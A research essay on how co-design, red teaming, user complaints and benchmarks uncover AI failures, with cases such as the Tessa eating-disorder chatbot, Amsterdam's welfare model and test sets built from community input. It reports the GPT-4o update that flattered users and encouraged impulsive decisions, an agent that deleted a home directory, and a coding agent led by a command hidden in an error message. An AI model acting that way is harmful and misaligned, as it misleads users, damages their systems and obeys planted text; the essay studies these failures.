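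Deng and colleagues don't regard personas as substitutes for people. For high-stakes uses, they recommend that someone from the community review each persona or help write it. Using a persona spares people from attacking their own identity, but it can also make the test less like anyone's real experience.

### How much belongs to the person and how much to the task

The task probably accounts for most of the difference in the kinds of failure people report. A 15-minute lesson had a larger effect on what the teenagers looked for than membership of the targeted group had on any result in *STAR*, though the two studies measured different things. Singh and colleagues point out that public red teaming also restricts people to evaluating existing systems. Kim's participants recorded each attack on a form with fields for a conversation, a stereotype and a rating, but nowhere to say that employers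 shouldn't use chatbots to screen applicants.

When the researchers interviewed the same participants after the attacks, they raised different problems. They worried that people rely too much on chatbots and that children might encounter prejudice without recognising it, and one proposed compulsory lessons on misuse. This comes close to comparing two tasks with the same people, but it wasn't designed as a comparison. The interview also always came after the attacks, which had given participants much of what they talked about.

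Organisers can also combine the tasks. At the CAMLIS conference, they told red teamers to attack the software and then assess how useful the official list of risks had been as a guide. This let testers object to the list itself, which they couldn't do on a form for recording successful attacks.

The person seems to matter more for the details of a test and for judging the answers. The tutor's scene, the impossible stitches and the objections to "positive" stereotypes all depended on what particular people knew or had lived through. A tester can follow instructions to look for prejudice against regional universities, but those instructions can't easily convey everything that would make a reply hurtful. *STAR* suggests that the person matters less once somebody has specified the harm and the group, at least for prejudices that outsiders know well.

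The effects of the method and the people are hardest to separate for failures of fit. A red team asked to discuss the county's housing model could well ask whether staff feel free to override a score, but it would need someone who works there to answer.

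## Which failures came to light only after release, and who noticed them?

When a failure harms people after release, either every method the developer used beforehand missed it, or somebody noticed it and the developer released the system anyway. Records of such harm are therefore a check on all the methods at once, though a rough one, because few records list the tests the developer ran.

### Users as auditors

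The claim that users see what experts miss goes back largely to *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021). In an everyday audit, people detect, question and make sense of an algorithm's harmful behaviour while using it for their own purposes. Nobody recruits them or sets them a task, so this is neither co-design nor red teaming.

The best-known example is Twitter's automatic photo cropping. A researcher posted a photo of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only him. Other users tested other photos and posted evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter said it had tested the cropping for bias before releasing it.

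Shen and colleagues also cite a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system. After release, the team learned that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Religion apparently wasn't on the team's list of biases to check, which fits Gaikwad's distinction between searching a list and noticing what it lacks. Anyone who uploaded a photograph of a mosque could have found the failure, so a workshop where Muslim participants tried the model might well have found it.

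Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases, nine of which began with a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. One was a programmer who saw that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas. Another was Joy Buolamwini, who later carried out the *Gender Shades* audit after face-analysis software failed to detect her face. Several of these people belonged to the group that the failure harmed and also knew enough about technology to investigate it. The cases are better evidence that people with both characteristics can find failures than that users in general can.

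The researchers started from cases they knew and then searched news and social media for words such as "auditing" and "bias". This method would miss complaints that attracted no attention, and it doesn't measure how many complaints were false alarms.

### Half a million Reddit posts

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for complaints on a much larger scale. The researchers, most of them at Google, took 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI or serious distress about it. The model then summarised these posts, merged the topics it found and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers deliberately gave it no expert taxonomy.

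The largest category was user frustration, at 45% of the posts, which consisted mostly of routine complaints about products. AI hallucinations and other inaccuracies came next at 16%, followed by psychological distress at 14%. A post could belong to more than one category.

Two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with that of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines risks from academic and industry frameworks. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24 expert subcategories, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Reddit users did mention such subjects, but too rarely for the model to include them. Mun's survey respondents also seldom mentioned large-scale harms such as environmental damage.

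In the other direction, the Reddit taxonomy included several harms that the MIT taxonomy lacked:

- delivery drivers and other gig workers complained about unpredictable pay set by algorithms
- people discovered that companies were using their data to train models, and had trouble opting out
- employees had to make AI tools work after managers adopted them too early
- users grieved when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot they were attached to

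About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, were about this grief. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Testing the new model could not have revealed this harm, because the harm came from withdrawing the old one. Users attached to GPT-4o could plausibly have predicted it in a co-design session, but only if OpenAI had told them its plans.

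The complaints about early adoption describe failures of fit, but other posts describe failures that red teams routinely look for. One user came back to find that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another case, a coding agent ran a malicious command hidden in an error message and let a hacker into the user's computer.

Rowe and colleagues also count finer detail as an advantage of their taxonomy, which has four kinds of privacy harm where they say the MIT taxonomy has one. But they had told the model to make the taxonomy "granular" and to divide every category into two to eight parts, so it would have split privacy up whatever the posts contained. Harms that experts had not listed, such as grief over a chatbot, are better evidence that users notice different things.

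The filter that selected the posts also made mistakes. Two researchers checked 50 accepted posts and 50 rejected ones. The filter's precision, the share of accepted posts that were about AI harm, was 0.70. If that holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts aren't about AI harm, although the later sorting may have set some of them aside.

Its recall, the share of all real harm posts that it accepted, was 0.97. This figure is probably too high, because half of the posts in the check were ones the filter had accepted, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. The published figures imply that the filter wrongly rejected one post in the check. If it also wrongly rejected one in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million posts left out, it missed about 102,500 posts and correctly accepted about 402,500:

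recall = 402,500 / (402,500 + 102,500) ≈ 0.80

One wrongly rejected post is very little to base an estimate on, so the true figure could be quite different.

Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population. Rowe and colleagues expect their taxonomy to underrepresent harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised groups. These groups include many of the people co-design organisers try hardest to recruit.

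The researchers chose the forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. Forums where people had complained mainly in early 2025 were less likely to qualify, which may explain some of the growth in complaints that the study reports.

Rowe and colleagues point out that posts showing the effects of product changes appeared in their data within days. However, their category for grief came from analysing all 18 months of data together. Anyone monitoring Reddit in August 2025 would first have had to recognise that the posts described a new kind of harm.

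### Developers' warnings and reported incidents

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared what developers warn about with what goes wrong. Developers who publish models on the website Hugging Face can describe the risks in a document called a model card. The researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from about 460,000 of these cards and compared them with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose reports come mostly from the news.

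| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other warnings were about bias and toxic content (44%) or technical failures (37%). These categories accounted for 27% and 24% of the incidents.

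Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. The gap for developers is large, but the comparison has a basic weakness, because a single entry about fraud with faked videos covers every such fraud, however many there are. If one risk on a list of 100 causes half of all incidents, it makes up only 1% of the list even though the list hasn't missed it.

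The developers' percentages also include repeated warnings. About 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the percentages may mostly reflect the contents of a few widely copied cards.

Neither source shows what a red team would have found. A developer can copy a warning onto a card without testing for the risk, or find a failure and leave it off. The incident reports generally don't show which tests were done before release. Rao and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out the views of end users and affected communities, so it can't show whether co-design would have filled the gaps.

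*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* categorizes what went wrong in each of 499 incidents. Malicious use contributed to 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and hallucination to 56. Weakness against adversarial prompts contributed to only 19 and failed safeguards to 13.

Red teams spend much of their time on those last two problems, which together account for at most 32 incidents, or about 6%. These counts are consistent with red teaming preventing most such failures before release, but also with the failures seldom causing the kind of harm that gets reported.

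Red teams also routinely test for malicious use, but their tests can't always prevent it. Many of the incidents involved fake sexual images of real people. Whenever the researchers could identify the tool that made them, it was based on an open-source model, which other people can modify after the developer has finished testing it.

Undisclosed and unwelcome uses are harder to find by testing a model's answers. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission pages. A single AI-generated story does little harm, and the editors weren't using the AI system themselves. The editors could probably have predicted the problem in a co-design session, but a chatbot developer would have had to think to invite them.

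In an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents, Velázquez and colleagues found that most harmed the person using the system, not outsiders. *A Closer Look* found the opposite and attributes its result to generative AI. But the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents and the later one used human coders, which may also have contributed to the difference.

Incident databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking. They also tend to miss failures that don't make the news. Deepfakes attract reporters, but employees may hide their use of AI at work, and a chatbot's pitying story about a man in a wheelchair, like those that Gadiraju's participants criticised, is unlikely to be covered. The databases are therefore a poor way to check for some of the failures that affected users report most often.

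### A chatbot that changed after its tests

Individual cases can show which tests a developer ran and what it did with the results. But people remember cases because testing missed the failure or the developer ignored a warning, so the memorable ones are a biased sample. If testing caught 950 of a system's 1,000 failures, all the case reports would still come from the other 50. Cases can therefore show how testing goes wrong but not how often. Any claim about whether a co-design session would have caught a particular failure is also an inference that depends on who would have attended and what they would have seen.

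Tessa was a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders in women at risk. Its designers wrote its replies in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team checked these replies in use. Over six months in 2019 and 2020, seven team members spent no more than 60 hours in total reviewing transcripts containing up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users.

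The review found that Tessa had given harmful replies. Asked when she had felt best about her body, one user wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral replies, and later found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* notes that the programme Tessa delivered also reduced concerns about weight and shape among women at risk.

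Cass, the company that operated Tessa, then added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass made the change in 2022 and said that its contract with the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) covered it. NEDA, which offered Tessa to the public, said nobody had told it about the change. So the tests had covered a different version from the one people were using.

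In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorder organisation, reported that Tessa had advised her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Somebody quickly removed the wording, though Cass and the original designers disagree about where it came from. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon recommended that she eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, about seven months after Ostroff's complaint.

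Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people. Recognising the danger took some knowledge of eating disorders. Both women had this knowledge from their work, and Maxwell also had it from personal experience.

A co-design session on the original Tessa probably wouldn't have caught this failure, because that version couldn't make up diet advice. Maxwell needed only a few questions to find it, so a session after the upgrade very plausibly would have caught it if people like her had been able to try the chatbot. A red team that included an eating disorder clinician would probably have found it just as quickly.

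Participants might also have prevented the failure by objecting to generative AI. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) designed a similar chatbot with seven psychologists and ten people who had recovered from eating disorders (*Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*). Both groups strongly supported using only prewritten replies, but some of them already knew what had happened with Tessa and mentioned it. In the project's first interviews, in April 2022, the safety concerns were mainly about whether a chatbot could handle a crisis, such as a suicidal user or a medical emergency.

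### A welfare model that affected people opposed

In Amsterdam, affected people saw the plans before release and objected. The city was developing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with errors.

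The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the Council told them to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the Council argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the use of personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Like the parents and caseworkers in the child welfare workshops, the Council rejected the system's purpose as well as its details.

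The developers removed age and some other variables but kept developing the model. In May 2022, they ran their first bias test and found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. They then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap nearly disappeared.

They measured the share of all applicants in a group whom the model flagged by mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depends on that choice. These are the figures for the original model:

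| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because more of the flags against them are mistaken. Software can calculate all four, but people have to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. Benefit recipients could help make that decision even if they can't do the calculations.

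In a 2023 pilot, the city used the model to assess nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. In its own summary, however, the city wrote that the model appeared to outperform the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

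The difference in error rates between men and women could easily be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time.

The city ended the project in November 2023, 20 months after the Council's letter, at an estimated cost of €535,000. It went back to using caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

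The Council was right to worry about discrimination, but its published objections didn't predict which groups the model would treat unfairly in the pilot. A general warning of bias is likely to prove correct, because there are many groups and many ways to measure fairness. No discussion could plausibly have revealed that the bias would reverse, because finding that out required data from real applications.

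Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city hadn't checked for. A co-design session might have caught this. If staff had asked the Council which groups to compare, somebody might well have suggested parents. One member had helped found a group for women on welfare, and in an earlier scandal the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud.

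### An update that test users liked

Users in a trial approved of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, so this failure was almost the reverse of Amsterdam's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions.

Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product, and it doesn't mention any for this update in its account. The only warning came from expert testers who had chatted with the model. Some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

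OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Some people inside the company had also noticed a symptom, but OpenAI didn't treat the testers' impressions as a reason to wait.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained that the model had become obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

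Users liked the update in testing but complained about it within days of its release. Both can happen because an A/B test measures the average reaction, whereas complaints can come from a small minority. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 had complained, that would have been 50,000 people, but a test group of 10,000 would have included only about one such person. Users' approval may also have contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had begun using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model.

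A co-design session in which people only chatted with the new version probably wouldn't have caught this failure, because participants in the sycophancy studies rated flattering answers more highly. A session might have caught it if the organisers had shown participants the model encouraging someone else's bad decision and asked what might happen next. An automated sycophancy test would have been more reliable, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding such tests.

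### A fault that appeared in long sessions

Users waited longer for an explanation in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, seemed to get worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on 14 April that some of the company's heaviest users were complaining about a decline in performance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three unrelated product changes that had affected different users at different times.

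One change, on 26 March, was supposed to remove the agent's earlier reasoning just once, after a user had left a session idle for over an hour. Willison (2026) notes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that a bug repeated the removal at every later step, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it instructed the agent to write less. This made the agent's programming worse, and Anthropic reversed the change four days later.

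Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. It also had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anyone who relies on users to find failures faces the same difficulty, because people complain about software all the time. The Reddit study, for example, found a large share of routine frustration. The users were right that something was wrong, but no one could tell from their own experience alone that there were three separate causes.

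devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, a summary of the company's explanation, adds that the idle-session bug had got past code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A co-design session would almost certainly have missed it too. Participants would have had to leave a long piece of work for over an hour, return to it and notice that the agent kept forgetting things. Field testing with heavy users over several days would have had a much better chance. So would an automated test that resumed old sessions, if somebody had thought of writing one.

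The instruction to write less had also looked fine in Anthropic's internal tests. After the complaints, according to devtake, the company compared results with and without particular instructions and measured a 3% drop in quality.

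## Can what affected users find be turned into tests that others can run?

After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic could measure the effect of a particular instruction and repeat that comparison before every later release, without waiting for anyone to complain. If every failure that affected users raise could become a test in this way, a co-design session would differ from red teaming and automated evaluation mainly in coming first, to supply ideas for tests that software would then run.

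Some findings can be turned into tests. For others, the test measures something narrower than what people complained about, and a few can't be turned into tests at all.

### From an account to a test

Converting a finding takes six steps:

1. Someone describes a harm they have experienced or fear.
2. Researchers put the account in a category with similar ones.
3. They define the category, which settles what belongs in it.
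4. They write prompts that are likely to bring out the harm.
5. They choose a rule for judging the answers.
6. Other people run the test on new models and compare the results.

Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) followed these steps to build *WinoQueer*, the LGBTQ+ test that GPT-3.5 later reproduced poorly. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. The researchers read the replies, picked out the main ways each group faced discrimination and reduced them to 182 short phrases. They combined these with sentence templates, names and words for nine identity groups to make 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test scores a model using simple arithmetic on the model's probabilities.

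The survey filled a gap left by earlier tests, which, according to Felkner and colleagues, treated being queer as a single yes-or-no attribute or were based on the assumption that every subgroup faces the same stereotypes. Those tests couldn't measure prejudice aimed specifically at bisexual people, for example.

But the finished test contains very little of what respondents experienced. Suppose a respondent lost her job because her employer thought bisexual people were unreliable. The test can include that stereotype but not her dismissal, so a model could score as perfectly neutral and still give her bad advice about what to do next.

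### Arguing over a definition

The *WinoQueer* respondents had no say in how the researchers defined and sorted their answers. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) held six two-hour workshops in New York on the definition itself, with 23 participants in total.

The workshops were about erasure. One of the researchers had helped to write a definition under which speech causes erasure if it disempowers a social group by making people or their circumstances seem more alike than they are, and so strengthens a harmful social hierarchy. The definition came with 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists or confusing it with another. Participants gave their own examples and definitions, then labelled sample statements, and only afterwards saw the researchers' version.

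Participants largely agreed with the list of 12 patterns. One had identified as Taiwanese and got the reply "you're a Chinese guy", which fits the list well. Participants came up with examples of six patterns themselves and accepted the other six when they saw them. Their acceptance of those six is weaker evidence, because the researchers noticed that people tended to approve of the definition once they saw it.

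Participants disputed what counts as erasure. Many labelled "No one has held a white man back" as harmful but not erasure, because they doubted that a dominant group could be a target. They accepted an event limited to women, but not an announcement that told trans women to make their own spaces. They also wondered whether it matters who is speaking, which is hard to answer when the speaker is a chatbot. Anyone who writes a judging rule has to decide these questions, and their decisions will change the scores.

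Participants also described four kinds of erasure that the definition didn't properly cover:

- leaving out or compressing information so that it changes the story
- making the same assumption across many answers
- failing to credit the culture something came from, as when a company sells mahjong as its own creation
- using labels such as "conspiracy theorist" or "MAGA" to dismiss what someone says

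Nguyen and colleagues proposed that the list include the failure to give credit and that the definition also cover patterns across answers. They left the labels as an open question because the labels describe political positions, not marginalised groups.

Software is better suited than people to checking for patterns across many answers. One love story about a man and a woman means little, but a participant said that a chatbot would be causing erasure if it assumed a couple like this "even after prompting 100 times". A program can easily send the prompt 100 times and count the stories about other couples, although someone still has to decide what share would be acceptable. Omission is much harder to test because the judge needs a list of what the answer should have included, and that list will also be incomplete.

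The researchers stopped before writing any test, so nobody knows whether the participants' changes would improve a test. The workshops were also open to any adult with experience of online media or AI, and about half of the participants used AI at work. Participants leaned politically liberal, which matters because the concept is so contested.

### Rules from African experts' questions

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) turned experts' questions into tests and ran them on safety classifiers. The questions came from a Google-led project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including doctors, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, wrote 8,091 queries. One query concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

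GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other models then wrote short conversations in which the chatbot either followed the rules or broke at least one, and Google Translate put everything into African languages. The classifiers had to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

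F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the conversations break a rule, as the method of writing them implies, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 is about 67 out of 100, which is a useful baseline for the results:

| Model | What it checks for | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed categories | 50 | 38 |
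| PolyGuard | Fixed categories, built for many languages | 58 | 61 |
| CultureGuard | Fixed categories, built for many languages | 87 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Rules supplied with each conversation | 97 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-3.1, a general-purpose model | Rules supplied with each conversation | 98 | 81 |

The English column is the most direct evidence on whether existing tools miss what local experts raise. Language wasn't an obstacle there, but Llama Guard 3 still did worse than it would have by flagging everything, so its categories probably don't cover much of what the experts had in mind. Models that received the rules did almost perfectly, which supports the idea that software can search for a harm once somebody has written it down.

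The drop in performance from English to African languages is a different problem, which Gaikwad's experiment also pointed to. Fourteen of the 15 models did best in English. Even DeepSeek-3.1's 81 isn't very far above the baseline.

However, the experts took part only in the first step. GPT-5 decided what counted as breaking a rule, and software checked only the form of the English rules and conversations. A Nigerian doctor might have written different rules. The near-perfect English scores may also be inflated, because models wrote the bad answers on request and may have made the violations easier to spot than a real chatbot's.

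Translation reduced the test material further, because the researchers discarded pairs of rules and conversations that fell below a quality threshold. They kept all 435 pairs in Swahili but only 98 of 388 in Igbo, and had to drop Tumbuka altogether. The test therefore has the least material in some of the languages that software handles worst. Other tests for the region have followed, including *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers refusals.

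### Health questions from India

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, involved affected people in more of the steps. They began their project, Samiksha, by interviewing five Indian health organisations. Fifteen paid workers who regularly use chatbots then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was what to do when older women at home say a mother should breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Many medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice exam questions, which have little room for a family disagreement.

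A group of 23 workers, 12 of whom had helped write the questions, rated three models' answers. Others can repeat the process, as *UPDESH* (2025) did with 4,399 questions about health, education, finance and law in 11 Indian languages.

The biggest loss occurred when the researchers wrote the rule for judging answers. The health organisations had advised that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details and should consider the user's family circumstances. The test allowed only one answer to each question, so the researchers reduced this advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. A chatbot that followed the advice and replied with a question could easily lose marks for being incomplete.

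Hamna and colleagues also tried to automate the judging. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave nearly all the answers high marks. Their ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the workers'. People most often chose the answers of Qwen3, a Chinese model, as the best, while GPT-4o most often chose Sarvam-M's. A developer who used GPT-4o as the judge to save money would therefore have chosen a different model.

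The low correlation may be partly due to erratic ratings from the workers, who said they found accuracy hard to judge. Erratic ratings can't correlate strongly with any other measure.

### Can software recognise the harm?

The ratings in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* give a clearer picture of how much depends on the question a judge has to answer. The researchers collected 175 ableist comments and 25 others. They had 130 disabled people, 60 people without disabilities and several AI models rate them from 1 to 10. These are the averages:

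| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| People without disabilities | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | – | – |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |

The classifiers and most of the language models underrated toxicity, but only Gemini clearly underrated ableism. Disabled people's average ratings for toxicity and ableism were almost the same, while GPT-4's and Claude's were about a point and a half higher for ableism. Naming the harm therefore seems to close much of the gap between the models' ratings and disabled people's, which is encouraging for anyone turning complaints into tests.

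Claude also produces false alarms. It gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a comment pointing out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33. A filter that relied on Claude might have deleted posts by people objecting to ableism. Models and disabled people can also give similar ratings on average but disagree widely about particular comments. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80.

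The evidence on later judges is mixed. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four language models could identify language about autism but often missed its offensive connotations. GPT-4o did better in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, but this may be because the task was easier, since GPT-4o is hardly newer than the models in the table. The strongest current models may well be better judges than any of these.

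### What a test leaves out

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour. One practitioner asked, "what if users believe this AI product shouldn't even exist?" No set of prompts can settle that, because prompts only test how the product responds. Prompts can't settle the objections to predictive models in child welfare either, though a trial of different policies could test any that are claims about outcomes.

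Harms that build up over months are also hard to turn into tests. A program can hold a very long conversation with a chatbot, but a simulated user can't become lonely or lose the habit of thinking for itself. Researchers could measure these harms properly by following real users for a year, but no developer could repeat that study before each release.

A fixed test can become outdated as norms change. Felkner and colleagues expect the language in their test to need updating. Words can also become acceptable within a community while remaining insults elsewhere, so a list of banned words wrongly flags people who have reclaimed a slur. *UbuntuGuard* offers a partial solution, because a community can rewrite a rule without retraining a classifier. But someone has to notice that the norm has changed, and that probably means talking to people again.

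A test with a single correct label also hides disagreement within a community, like that among the *DisaBench* annotators over pity. In the Samiksha interviews, one organisation favoured reassurance even if it was slightly optimistic, while another put complete and well-sourced facts first. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that taking a majority vote can make the problem worse. Suppose two of ten raters belong to the group that an answer insults. If only those two recognise the insult, the answer is labelled harmless. Reporting each group's ratings separately avoids this, but then a company no longer has a single number to track.

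### Why companies seldom make the connection

A test is useful only if people run it. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate language-model systems for representational harms, which are harms caused by how a system portrays a group. Each practitioner had decided against using at least one public test.

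Practitioners' most common objection was that public tests didn't fit their product. This is especially likely with community-built tests, because a test as specific as one of health advice in Malayalam usually doesn't match what another team needs. Some practitioners distrusted tests that didn't clearly define what they measured or that contained obvious labelling mistakes. Half of the practitioners were uneasy about using any public dataset, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Publishing a community's test so that everyone can run it may therefore make it less trustworthy.

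Practitioners also faced obstacles unrelated to test quality. They lacked time to search for tests, and some put off measuring a harm if they didn't already know how to fix it. One said their organisation preferred a short list of perhaps 30 cases that must never fail. It isn't obvious how to choose such a list from *WinoQueer*'s 45,540 pairs.

These interviews show which obstacles exist but not how common they are. Unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners led to one interview, and the researchers suspect that people who had struggled with public tests were more willing to talk.

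Red teams are often even further from users. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after the developers had built the software. Few used research on users, and the interviewees gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. At one social media company, four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only those words. A complaint that a chatbot pities disabled people is hard to express as a keyword.

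One of the companies surveyed its users and found that older people who had received false information through its technology were unlikely to trust it again. A red team can check for false information, but it can't learn from the chatbot's replies how long the loss of trust lasts.

Turning complaints into scores can also make them less persuasive inside a company. Five of the practitioners in Deng's study involved users partly to gather quotations that would persuade their colleagues. One said that users' bad experiences motivate business owners "way better than numbers". The original accounts are therefore worth keeping alongside the test.

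### Participation and red teaming for show

Sceptics about participation say that a company can hold a workshop, publicise it and change nothing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge research showing that participants are often consulted without gaining lasting influence over what developers evaluate or how. Their own workshops fit this description, since the researchers kept the final say over the definition of erasure and said so openly.

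The researchers argue that nobody can hold workshops for every model and every update, but once people have helped to define a harm, software can apply their definition thousands of times. This addresses the lack of time well, but it leaves power with the researchers, who still choose which of the participants' additions to accept. Similarly, Amsterdam's Participation Council saw changes to the welfare model but not the halt it had asked for.

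Unlike a workshop report, a public test lets participants, and anyone else with access to the next model, check whether it still fails. The developer then can't easily claim to have fixed the problem if it hasn't.

Red teaming has also been accused of being theatre. *Organization Matters* concludes that companies struggling to catch up with competitors may treat it as "a symbolic gesture to satisfy compliance demands". One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst.

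These are individual accounts, and red teams clearly find serious flaws, such as the one in Microsoft's video-processing service. One of the Chinese teams paused the sensors that supplied an AI weather-prediction system. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The test was genuine, but the managers wanted to use the result for show.

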